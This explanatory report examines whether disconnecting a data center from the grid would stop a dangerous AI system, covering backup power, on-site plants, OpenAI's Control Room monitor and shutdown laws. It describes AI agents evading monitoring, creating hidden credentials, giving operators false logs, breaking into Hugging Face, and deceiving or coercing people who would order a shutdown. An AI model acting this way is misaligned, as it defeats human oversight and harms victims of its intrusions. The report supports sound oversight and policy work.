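# Backup generators, on-site fuel and private power plants: would cutting a data center off the grid stop it?

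## How a data center gets its power, and why cutting it is proposed as a way to stop AI

A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. AI companies train and run their most capable systems in the largest data centers. Because computers can't run without electricity, people often propose cutting the power as a last resort against a dangerous AI system, such as one that has escaped its operator's control or one that somebody is using for a large cyberattack.

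The simplest way to cut a data center's power is grid disconnection, in which the utility disconnects the site so that no public electricity reaches it. The goal is a halt, meaning that the chips running the AI system have no power and cannot restart on their own. A halt may come long after disconnection, because engineers design data centers to keep running when the grid fails, and many sites have batteries, diesel generators or even a power plant of their own. Whether grid disconnection leads to a halt, and how soon, depends on the equipment and fuel at the site.

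### From the transmission line to the chip

Large data centers tend to follow a similar electrical plan. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (2026), by Challa, Zhou and Jhala of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, describes a generic version. The design is for planners who have to estimate what equipment a site of a given size will contain.

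Power comes in on a high-voltage transmission line and enters a substation, where transformers lower it to a medium voltage, typically between 12 and 35 kilovolts. The substation also holds the utility's meter, protective gear and the switches that can disconnect the customer. A site below 100 megawatts can often use a single substation. Bigger campuses need several, so a large AI site may have more than one grid connection, and an order to disconnect it has to cover them all.

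Everything past the meter is on the customer's side, or "behind the meter". Medium-voltage switchgear (cabinets of heavy switches and circuit breakers) splits the supply among separate feeders, each running to a block of equipment that Challa and colleagues call a power pod. In the pod, another transformer lowers the voltage, and the current passes through a switchboard, a transfer switch and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Distribution units then deliver it to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the computers. According to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), racks conventionally use a 48-volt direct-current supply, which converters on the computers' boards reduce to about 12 volts and then to about 1 volt at the processor.

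Other sources of power connect to this chain at different points, all behind the meter. The UPS contains batteries or flywheels and powers the computers from the moment the grid fails until the generators start. Song and colleagues also describe designs that put batteries in the rack. Backup generators connect one step earlier in the chain, at the transfer switch. They are mostly diesel and normally stand idle. They start if an outage lasts longer than a brief disturbance, and the switch then connects the pod to them. On-site primary power is a plant on or next to the site that supplies it in normal operation. It usually connects further up, at the medium-voltage switchgear, where it can feed many pods, and may consist of gas turbines, fuel cells or solar panels. A site is in island operation when local generation powers it without a working grid connection.

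A utility can cut its supply to a data center at one point or a few, but the site's own backup power is spread across dozens of places and starts automatically in each. For 100 megawatts of computers in pods of 2.5 megawatts each, Challa and colleagues count 40 pods, and therefore 40 standby generators, 40 transfer switches and 160 UPS modules, each with a battery cabinet. At 500 megawatts there are 200 generators and 800 UPS modules. These counts exclude spares, which the very large sites run by companies such as Microsoft typically have. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes two common schemes for spares, one with an extra unit for each set of critical components and one that duplicates the whole power path.

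### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

Estimating how long a site can last requires knowing about both load and energy. Load is the power a site draws at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is power used over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site with a steady load of 100 MW uses 100 MWh in an hour.

If that site has batteries holding 25 MWh when the utility disconnects it, they can carry its 100 MW load for 25 ÷ 100 = 0.25 hours, or fifteen minutes. This is the site's runtime on batteries, where runtime means how long a site can carry a stated load after grid disconnection without new fuel. The batteries must also be able to deliver 100 MW at once, since a set that could release only 50 MW could not carry the full load. For generators, an inspector can likewise use their rating in megawatts to determine whether they can carry the site, and the fuel in the tanks to determine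 how long.

On-site energy lasts longer if the load falls. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when processors pause during training runs to exchange results or save their work, a facility's power can drop within seconds toward 20 to 25 percent of its full level, then recover just as fast. At 25 MW, the batteries in the example would last an hour. A cluster idling at that level has stopped computing, but it has not been halted, because its chips still have power and can resume at any moment. An operator could therefore pause most of the work to make the on-site energy last through a longer grid disconnection.

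A data center also uses power for cooling and loses some in its electrical equipment. Planners account for this by multiplying the computers' demand by a factor, and Challa and colleagues use factors of 1.1 to 1.3. A site with 100 MW of computers therefore draws about 110 to 130 MW, and its backup has to cover most of the extra too to keep the computers running at full power.

### Why power looks like a lever

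The argument for cutting the power begins with the fact that large AI data centers draw so much electricity from the grid that the utility knows where it goes. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a 2024 language model, on 16,000 processors. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a recent system that fills one rack and has 72 processors, consumes between 190 and 230 kilowatts, according to Mughees and colleagues, so 100 megawatts of computing is roughly 500 such racks, or 36,000 processors. AI campuses now need hundreds of megawatts, and several announced projects approach or pass 1,000.

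Engineers can take jobs abroad and smugglers can carry chips across a border, but nobody can move a data center. It needs land, cooling, transformers and transmission lines, which take years to replace. Song and colleagues estimate that building a data center takes 18 to 36 months and the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. A new project takes about 7 years from planning to connection in Virginia and 10 in Amsterdam or Tokyo, but only 2.5 in Dallas. Waiting times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. An operator who loses power at one site therefore cannot build another during the crisis.

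A model can move because its weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file, and another data center with spare processors could run a copy. Cutting the power can therefore affect only systems on hardware that somebody has located. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws the same limit when it contrasts a model on known infrastructure with activity spread over many machines and organizations.

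A data center's power depends on a utility, equipment makers and the agencies that issue permits, none of which the AI company controls. Outsiders can therefore intervene without relying on the company's own software. If an AI system has deceived its operators or tampered with the programs that monitor it, other software controls may fail along with those programs, but a utility crew would not need the system's cooperation to cut the power at a substation.

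The electricity sector is also heavily regulated already, which some people see as a political advantage. Ulrik Horn, writing as a specialist in the electric grid, argues in a short forum post that government bodies could require a "kill switch" for data centers on grounds of grid health alone, without appealing to AI safety. This is plausible, but a switch meant to protect the grid only has to disconnect the site from it, and the computers inside could keep running on diesel generators.

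### How far the proposals go

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, discuss emergency shutdown in an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). The paper is mainly about slower, negotiated restrictions. They judge that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are confined to data centers, and in the main text they rate data-center controls, including kill switches for chips, as facing no technological hurdles. They think the hard part is finding the hardware. A system that had spread to many personal computers could be effectively impossible to track down, and they are unsure whether anything could shut it down, though they list switching off parts of the electrical grid as a subject for further research. They do not discuss generators or batteries,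 which account for much of the difficulty at a single site.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in an earlier work from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more exact and list unplugging a data center from both its primary and backup supply. They propose this mainly as a way for a government that has agreed not to carry out a large training run to prove that its chips lack the power to do so. Other countries could check by measuring the site's power draw, if they also know what generation the site has, or perhaps by thermal imaging. Unplugging everything would also stop any important non-AI computing in the building, so they advise against housing the two together. A narrower option is to unplug only the AI chips and have cameras or inspectors confirm it.

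A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would make this mandatory. If the treaty's technical body could not be confident that AI hardware was free of prohibited uses, the owner would have to power it off, and on-site inspectors or another approved method would keep confirming that it stayed off. Under both schemes, someone with authority over the site also switches off the backup power, and inspectors can check the site. A utility acting alone from outside can do neither.

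Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for cases where cooperation is lacking, including an AI system that works against the people trying to stop it. The framework lists five kinds of infrastructure that such a system needs to operate at global scale: data centers, networks, robots, production, and power generation and distribution. It sorts responses into three classes by how much damage they do. The lowest class covers measures that affect at most one facility, and the middle class covers shutting down groups of computing clusters or large parts of a network. A widespread power shutdown is in the highest class because it would probably harm billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control over the future.

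Cutting the power can mean disconnecting one known site, where the harm would be local, or blacking out a region in the hope of reaching hardware that nobody has located, which could itself be a catastrophe. The argument that cutting power is a practical way to stop AI depends almost entirely on disconnecting known sites. Kill-switch bills and a Brown University white paper address the separate question of who could lawfully order such a disconnection.

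Gruetzemacher adds that automatic emergency controls should be designed to cause disconnection if they fail or somebody compromises them. Data center designers, by contrast, assume that any loss of supply is an accident, and they arrange the equipment so that the computers stay on.

Some proposals would set conditions on a data center's grid connection well before an emergency. A company asking for several hundred megawatts would have to disclose what kind of AI work the site will do or accept emergency curtailment, an ordered or agreed cut in the power it takes from the grid. Private generation also offers a way around these rules, because a company that can power its site without the utility has much less reason to accept the utility's terms.

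### One source out of two or three

Cutting a data center off the grid removes one source of power, and many large sites have two or three. This is the main objection to relying on grid disconnection to stop AI.

Grid faults have already caused large data centers to switch to backup power. On July 10, 2024, a fault hit a 230-kilovolt transmission line in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, and their demand on the grid suddenly fell by about 1,500 MW. Mughees and colleagues explain that multiple facilities had transferred their demand to backup systems behind the meter. A similar fault in the same area in July 2026 took more than 3,000 MW of demand off the grid. These events are good evidence that a large data center can leave the grid within seconds without shutting down, but both disturbances were brief, so they don't show that the sites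 could have run on backup power for a day, or even an hour.

Pressure on the grid is leading more data centers to add a second source of power. The long wait for a grid connection, which makes cutting the supply look like an effective way to stop AI, also gives developers a reason to build their own plants, and some grid operators encourage it. Song and colleagues report that EirGrid, the Irish operator, has required data centers of about 10 MW or more to provide generation on site or nearby since December 2025. In January 2026 PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, published plans for a special process for large customers that bring their own generation. A site that meets such a rule may still depend on the grid, since a nearby plant may reach it only through public lines, and not every plant can run in island operation.

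Some data centers rely on the grid and keep diesel generators in reserve. Others run on their own gas plants with no grid connection, so the utility has nothing to disconnect.

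## Who can order a power cut, and how quickly it would have to work

Whether backup power defeats a grid disconnection depends partly on what the authorities are trying to stop, because a day's supply of diesel prevents them from achieving some goals but makes little difference to others.

Pausing a training run is usually the least urgent reason to cut power. If the model has no way to reach outside systems, a day's delay means only one more day of training. Developers save the state of a run at intervals, so it can resume later with little lost work. A government enforcing a treaty limit on training could reasonably disconnect the site from the grid and wait for its backup fuel to run out.

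A company that stops offering a model to its customers needs to act faster, because any harm grows with use. It rarely needs to cut the power, since it can refuse customers' requests while the chips keep running. But businesses that rely on the model may need some delay to switch to something else.

An active attack by an AI agent leaves the least time to cut the power. An agent, a system that carries out long tasks by operating software itself, can break into computers around the clock and may copy itself to another data center. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, warns that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Before a utility opens a switch, somebody has to notice the attack, decide that it justifies a shutdown, find the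 hardware and get an order to a person who can carry it out. After the switch opens, the site's own power still has to run out, or staff have to switch it off.

### Stopping the model in software

An operator whose software still works can stop a model far sooner than a utility can. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has built a central system that tracks the jobs on its research computers and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI gives this figure in *Control Room* and *Managing frontier AI risk*, both published in November 2026.

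According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a second AI model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alarm or suspend the job, depending on the risk. To suspend a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

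If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it. Gruetzemacher asked for emergency controls to be designed this way.

A software stop leaves the chips free to take on another job, so it is not a halt. What it can stop also depends on where the model is running and what it is doing. Control Room acts on requests for model output, including the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training). In the earlier stage of training, a model learns from existing text without such requests, so stopping that work would presumably take another control. OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements. Control Room could not stop a stolen copy of a model on somebody else's computers, because requests to that copy would not go through it.

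The 35 seconds also excludes the time that people or monitors need to decide. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that an earlier alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop. If a company takes an hour to act on an alert, the total delay is an hour and 35 seconds.

Software is still the better tool when it works, because it is faster than a power cut and can stop one job without affecting the rest of the building. The case for cutting the power applies only when the software has failed or the people in charge of it won't use it.

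### The Brown University white paper

Colgan and colleagues study loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Their white paper, which Brown's Climate Solutions Lab published on October 28, 2026, covers only the United States. They leave out deliberate misuse and ordinary breakdowns because officials can order an owner to act in those cases. They rank the power cut last among the possible responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

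| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily cut its network access and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers that the developer doesn't control |
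| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, building operator | Many firms have to act, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

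There are already signs of trouble on the two lowest rungs. Colgan and colleagues report that agents in testing may be able to evade monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

The highest level of escalation matters only when the lower ones fail. The developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or may be unable to. The AI system may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it. People may also fail to agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures could easily happen together, since a capable system could cause them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would order a shutdown.

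They chose a mid-sized incident because they think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a data center that rents space to many companies. The license gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of its access, and it begins extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing wrong because the agent has been giving it false logs.

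Colgan and colleagues conclude that even if officials knew all this and wanted to cut the power, neither federal nor state authorities could do it quickly within the law. They call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop." If the private firms involved wouldn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically need a court order, which could compel an unwilling data center operator but would take time to get. Forcing internet companies to isolate the site would mean reaching many private parties, and a single missed connection could leave the agent online.

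In their white paper, Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. On backup power, they cite two recent events in which data centers kept running after losing their grid connection. They also think current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and don't adequately address how to carry out that decision.

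### Does the finding hold up?

The US government has already shut down AI models without cutting their power. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic cannot check its users' nationality at scale, so in practice the order shut both models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, describes the case. The government therefore has some power over a company that controls its models and obeys. The order would have done little in the Brown scenario, where the developer can't reach the agent.

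Going to court may be quicker than it sounds, because American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes without hearing the other side first. The agent in the scenario has been at work for weeks, so one more day might add little damage. But if the agent reads its firm's email, it might learn of the case and could use the day to move elsewhere.

The scenario also probably overstates the need for a grid disconnection. The company that owns the building is independent of the agent and has staff who can switch off the rented racks, with or without grid power. If investigators showed it that a tenant's machines were attacking hospitals, it would have strong reasons to help. Colgan and colleagues allow for this by turning to the courts only when private firms won't act. Disconnecting the whole building would also put every other tenant on backup power.

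Serving a model to users takes much less computing than training it, so the sites that do it are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than a large training cluster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the related point that strong systems run across many machines and there is no single plug to pull. Officials can more easily find a cluster drawing hundreds of megawatts, but they may still struggle to tell whether a particular agent is running there.

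Even an undisputed legal right to disconnect any data center from the grid within a minute would not cut off its on-site power, so the objection about backup power still applies.

### Emergency orders that move data centers onto generators

Federal officials can already authorize grid operators to take data centers off the grid, but the purpose is to prevent blackouts. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department issue emergency orders on electricity supply. The department has generally used these orders to let power plants run at full output during heat waves and cold snaps, exempt from the usual pollution rules.

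During a large winter storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright began issuing a new kind of order that allows grid operators to direct large power users, including data centers, to switch to their own backup generators. Hoplamazian, in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*, counts six such orders from May into the summer, including extensions of earlier ones. They went to PJM and to Southwest Power Pool, whose territory stretches from Montana to Louisiana. Together the two operators cover parts of 30 states.

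Neither operator had used the authority as of July. PJM came close early that month, when demand on its system set a record and it warned large users to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes. Grid operators evidently think users can switch that quickly, which is much faster than any court could act. But coordination may be a weak point. Junbo Zhao, an engineer at Dartmouth College, told Hoplamazian that data centers and grid operators have no dedicated arrangement for working together.

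These orders leave the computers running. A data center that obeys one disconnects from the grid and runs on its own generators for as long as its diesel lasts, which leaves more grid power for everyone else. The orders can also let the generators run longer, because emissions during the emergency don't count toward a facility's limits.

Officials might try to use section 202(c) against a rogue AI system, but the recent orders address electricity shortages, and a company could challenge an order issued for such a different purpose. The department might have a better argument if an agent had broken into electric utilities, as in the Brown scenario. Even then, an order modeled on the existing ones would only make the site switch to its generators.

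PJM has proposed a more permanent arrangement, with a registry of large users that would record where they are and whether they have brought their own supply to the grid. In an emergency, PJM could force users that haven't brought their own supply to reduce demand or switch to backup power. This makes sense for protecting the grid, since a customer that brings new generation adds less to the shortage. But the exemption is unhelpful to anyone trying to stop an AI system, because it could spare some of the sites best able to run without the utility. The registry might be more useful for that purpose than the authority to curtail.

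### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas put similar powers into state law in 2025 with *S.B. No. 6*, which applies to large customers of the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The law has separate rules for backup generation, controlled blackouts and voluntary cuts.

Under the rule on backup generation, ERCOT may direct a utility to require a large customer with backup generators to "either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load," but only after ERCOT has used nearly all the other services it can buy to balance the grid. A data center can therefore comply by running its generators, without turning off any computers. COMPASS (2025), a policy summary from the University of Texas, adds that the rule covers backup generation that can serve at least half of a site's demand and can't export power to the grid. Customers have to tell their utility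 about this generation, and the utility passes the information to ERCOT. Unlike the federal orders, this rule doesn't override environmental limits.

A data center that meets the 50 percent threshold could still do a lot of computing without grid power. A site with a 200 MW load would meet it with 100 MW of generators. If the utility cut all grid power, the operator could switch off other customers' machines and give most of the generators' output to one AI system.

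The rule on controlled blackouts is tougher. When a grid is close to collapse, its operator can order utilities to disconnect customers, a measure called firm load shed. The law firm Butler Snow's summary, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, says that non-critical customers connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025 must take their share of these cuts. According to an official analysis for the Texas Legislature, large customers at that voltage must also install equipment that makes the cut possible. This comes close to the kill switch that Horn proposed on grounds of grid health, and it has the same weakness, because the site's own generators can still run. The rule also doesn't cover data centers that connected before the cutoff date.

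The law creates a voluntary program in which customers of 75 MW or more can reduce their demand or switch to backup power at the utility's request, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The program requires at least 24 hours' notice, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*, so it could suit a planned pause in training but would be too slow to help against an attack.

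### Proposed shutdown powers in Britain

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that targets data centers directly. The amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would allow regulations giving a government minister the power to order the shutdown of a data center or of AI systems in it. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent. The House of Commons had not considered it as of June 3, 2026.

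The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security and severe harm to human life. The regulations would also have to require operators to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, provide secure channels for receiving the order and hold regular drills. Failing to comply would be a crime. If the minister reasonably suspected such an offense, officials could close the premises, turn systems off themselves or take any other action needed to control the risk.

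The amendment doesn't mention generators or batteries, but its wording is broad enough to cover them. An order to shut down a data center means the computers must stop, whatever powers them, and the required equipment could include a switch that also blocks the backup supply. The drills would test whether the equipment worked. Of the measures discussed here, this one comes closest to addressing Colgan and colleagues' complaint that policymakers neglect implementation.

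It applies only if the AI system behind the emergency is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model still in training might not qualify, nor might the agent in the Brown scenario, which one firm uses for its own business.

### The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would instead make the AI company responsible for shutting down its system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, remove users' access and shut the system down. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order a company to use those controls in response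 to a serious incident.

Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown order, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, and an AI system hiding its capabilities or actions from its monitors. They also include loss of control, such as when a system gains unauthorized access to its own weights. The department could therefore act before anyone died. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

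The bill has no provisions on electricity supply, generators or batteries. If a company's software controls had failed, an order to shut down the system might require the company to turn off the power, including backup power, in a building it owned. But the bill doesn't state this explicitly, and it gives the department no authority over a separate data center operator or a utility. The department could inspect the site to check compliance, but only after the company had confirmed that it had carried out the order.

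The bill would also give a company up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is far too long for an active attack. It doesn't specify how many minutes or hours a shutdown may take. The department could act sooner if it heard of the problem some other way.

Coverage is limited to systems trained with more than $100 million of computing and to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The medium-sized firm in the Brown scenario would probably not be covered. The developer might be, but it could not shut down an agent it doesn't control. The department would review its definitions every year, so it could widen coverage later.

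Even the incident that preceded the bill might not have qualified under it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to companies that offer their systems to others. A breach of an outside company may no longer count as structured testing, but settling that legal question could take much longer than 35 seconds.

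In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Otherwise it will lapse and he will have to introduce it again.

### The case against a shutdown power

A government with the power to shut down AI systems could mistakenly stop a harmless model that many people need. Officials might have incomplete information, since loss of control is hard to recognize from outside. An agent that can falsify logs to look harmless could also make a competing system look dangerous. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses could lose a service they depend on because of an incident unrelated to them.

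A government could also abuse this power by threatening a company with a shutdown over its politics or to win a contract dispute. Writing about the Commerce Department order, Rozenshtein complains that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced models but no coherent legal standard for using it. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, likewise find it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. An order can also harm people it isn't aimed at. The Commerce Department's was directed at foreign nationals, but it took the models away from Americans too.

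The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch itself could be dangerous if hospitals or power companies came to rely on a model and hackers, or the AI system itself, gained control of the switch. The risk is real, but it is much greater for a remote software control that reaches every user than for an order that staff carry out by hand at one site.

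Supporters of the US bill, including the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, can point to several safeguards. The department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. In Britain, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If officials stepped in to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

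Most of these protections take effect after the shutdown. In the US bill, a request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. That is reasonable for an attack in progress, because holding a hearing first could give the agent time to escape. It is much harder to defend for a training run on an isolated cluster, where a few days' delay does little harm and a judge could hear both sides first. A shutdown law could set a different procedure for each case, but neither proposal does.

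An order to the site operator could also cover only particular racks, which would limit the harm to other users. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar option of unplugging only the AI chips.

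## Finding out what power a site has of its own

To judge what a grid disconnection would do to a data center, an official has to know what else can power it and which computers that supply reaches. The site's engineers can answer this from their drawings, and the utility may know part of it. Anyone without their help has to work from permits, contracts and photographs, which often don't match the equipment on site.

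### Four ways of connecting a site

Companies use "behind-the-meter", "off-grid", "islanded" and "co-located" almost interchangeably, so the label in a press release doesn't reliably show what a site can do without the grid. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) sort sites by their electrical connection instead. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI chip and data center industries.

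A grid-supplied data center takes all its normal power from the public network, and any on-site generators are only for backup. A grid-parallel data center can draw on the grid and its own plant at the same time. The plant might supply a small part of the load or more than the site needs.

An export-only data center runs on its own power plant, and its owner may sell surplus power to the grid but not buy any. A utility that disconnected this site wouldn't reduce its power supply. It could still cause an outage, because the grid helps keep the plant's frequency steady, and a plant that can't do this alone will shut down. An off-grid data center has no working connection to the grid.

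Grid-parallel sites vary the most. Holbrook and colleagues give three versions of a 1,000 MW data center, which differ in plant size and import limit, the most power the site may take from the grid. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures, assuming that every generator works, the plant can run in island operation and the site has no other backup.

| Version | Own plant | Import limit | Load it can carry after grid disconnection | Load it can carry if only the plant stops |
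|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-led | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Plant-led, full import | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Plant-led, limited import | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW |

Disconnecting the grid removes three quarters of the power at the grid-led site and none at either plant-led site. The plant-led site with full import could also run on grid power alone if its plant stopped, so the authorities would have to cut both supplies at once to shut it down.

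Even the grid-led site might not stop. After cooling and losses, its own 250 MW could run roughly 70,000 to 80,000 Vera Rubin processors, several times as many as the older processors Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. The site's controls would first have to drop the other 750 MW of demand almost instantly, because a plant facing demand of four times its capacity would shut itself down.

### Drawing up the inventory

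The inventory should list every power source behind the meter. For each one, an inspector should note its capacity, its fuel, whether it can start and run without the grid, and which halls (rooms of computers) it feeds.

A plant's nameplate capacity, the manufacturer's figure, is usually higher than what the plant can deliver. Manufacturers rate gas turbines at 15°C, and Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis of on-site power written for investors, estimates that turbines lose 5 to 10 percent of their output for each 10°C above that. On a 45°C afternoon, turbines derived from aircraft engines might deliver a quarter less than their rating. Some units will also be out for repair, so owners build more capacity than they need. At a campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is pairing 900 MW of generation with 672 MW of computers for Microsoft, or 1.34 MW of generation for each megawatt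 of computing. An inspector can judge whether a plant could carry its site alone by subtracting the largest unit's output from the plant's total in hot weather and comparing the result with the site's load.

The inspector should record how much fuel the site stores and how more would arrive. Gas usually comes by pipeline, but some suppliers truck compressed gas to sites whose pipelines aren't ready. A few sites need no fuel deliveries. In Sparks, Nevada, Crusoe and Redwood Materials run a small data center on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup.

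Batteries belong on the list even where they are used mainly to smooth out swings in the load. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 study by the market intelligence firm Cleanview, Thomas describes a plant that the energy company Williams is building for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio. It will have 350 MW of gas generation, plus batteries that can deliver 339 MW and hold 678 MWh. Fully charged, the batteries could run at full output for two hours after the gas stopped.

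Some generators need outside power for their pumps and controls before they can start. Starting without it is called a black start. A plant that is already running when the grid fails may not need one, but a plant that is idle or shuts down during the changeover does. Thomas notes that Caterpillar's gas engines of about 2 MW can make a black start in under ten seconds with no extra equipment. A site that has them could restart by itself until somebody disabled them or removed their fuel.

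Whether cutting the grid connection stops an AI system can depend entirely on which halls the on-site power sources feed. At its Fairwater site in Atlanta, Microsoft chose a location with a reliable grid supply and left out on-site generation and UPS equipment for its AI processors. Cutting the grid connection should stop those processors at once, although other equipment in the building may have backup. Holbrook and colleagues see a clear trend toward fewer spares in new designs, so some of the newest AI halls may be easier to stop than an ordinary company's servers.

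An off-grid site can have more than one source of power. When the gas turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours in 2026, the site ran on diesel generators, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*.

### What an official can learn from each record

The quickest place to start is with companies that already have the answers. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, asks data centers how long their batteries and generators can carry the load, whether they can run in island operation and how much computing they can move elsewhere. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, asks about on-site generation and UPS settings. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) recounts that NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centers on May 4, 2026, but Occam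 Edge points out that the alert carries no penalties. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 requires customers to tell their utility about larger backup generators.

Air permits are the best public source on equipment. Thomas found that they often list turbine models and capacities that developers leave out of press releases. But a permit only allows a developer to build or run the equipment. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas got its standard permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. That permit is no evidence that the developer had bought equipment, signed a tenant or secured gas.

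Developers also change their plans after applying. The developer of Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for Oracle and OpenAI, applied in November 2025 to power it with two turbine plants, one with 54 turbines. In April 2026, the developer withdrew both applications and proposed fuel cells instead. A permit file can also omit machines that are running, because regulators may exempt mobile units that stay for less than a year. At the Southaven plant of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, the turbines in operation were not the ones in the permit.

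A site's equipment list is a better guide to how much power it can produce than its emissions cap, which limits total emissions over a year. One of the turbine plants for Project Jupiter could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides in a year of continuous running. The developer asked for a cap of 248.9 tons, just below the level that triggers a stricter federal review. Under that cap, the plant could still have run at full power for almost six months, far longer than any emergency.

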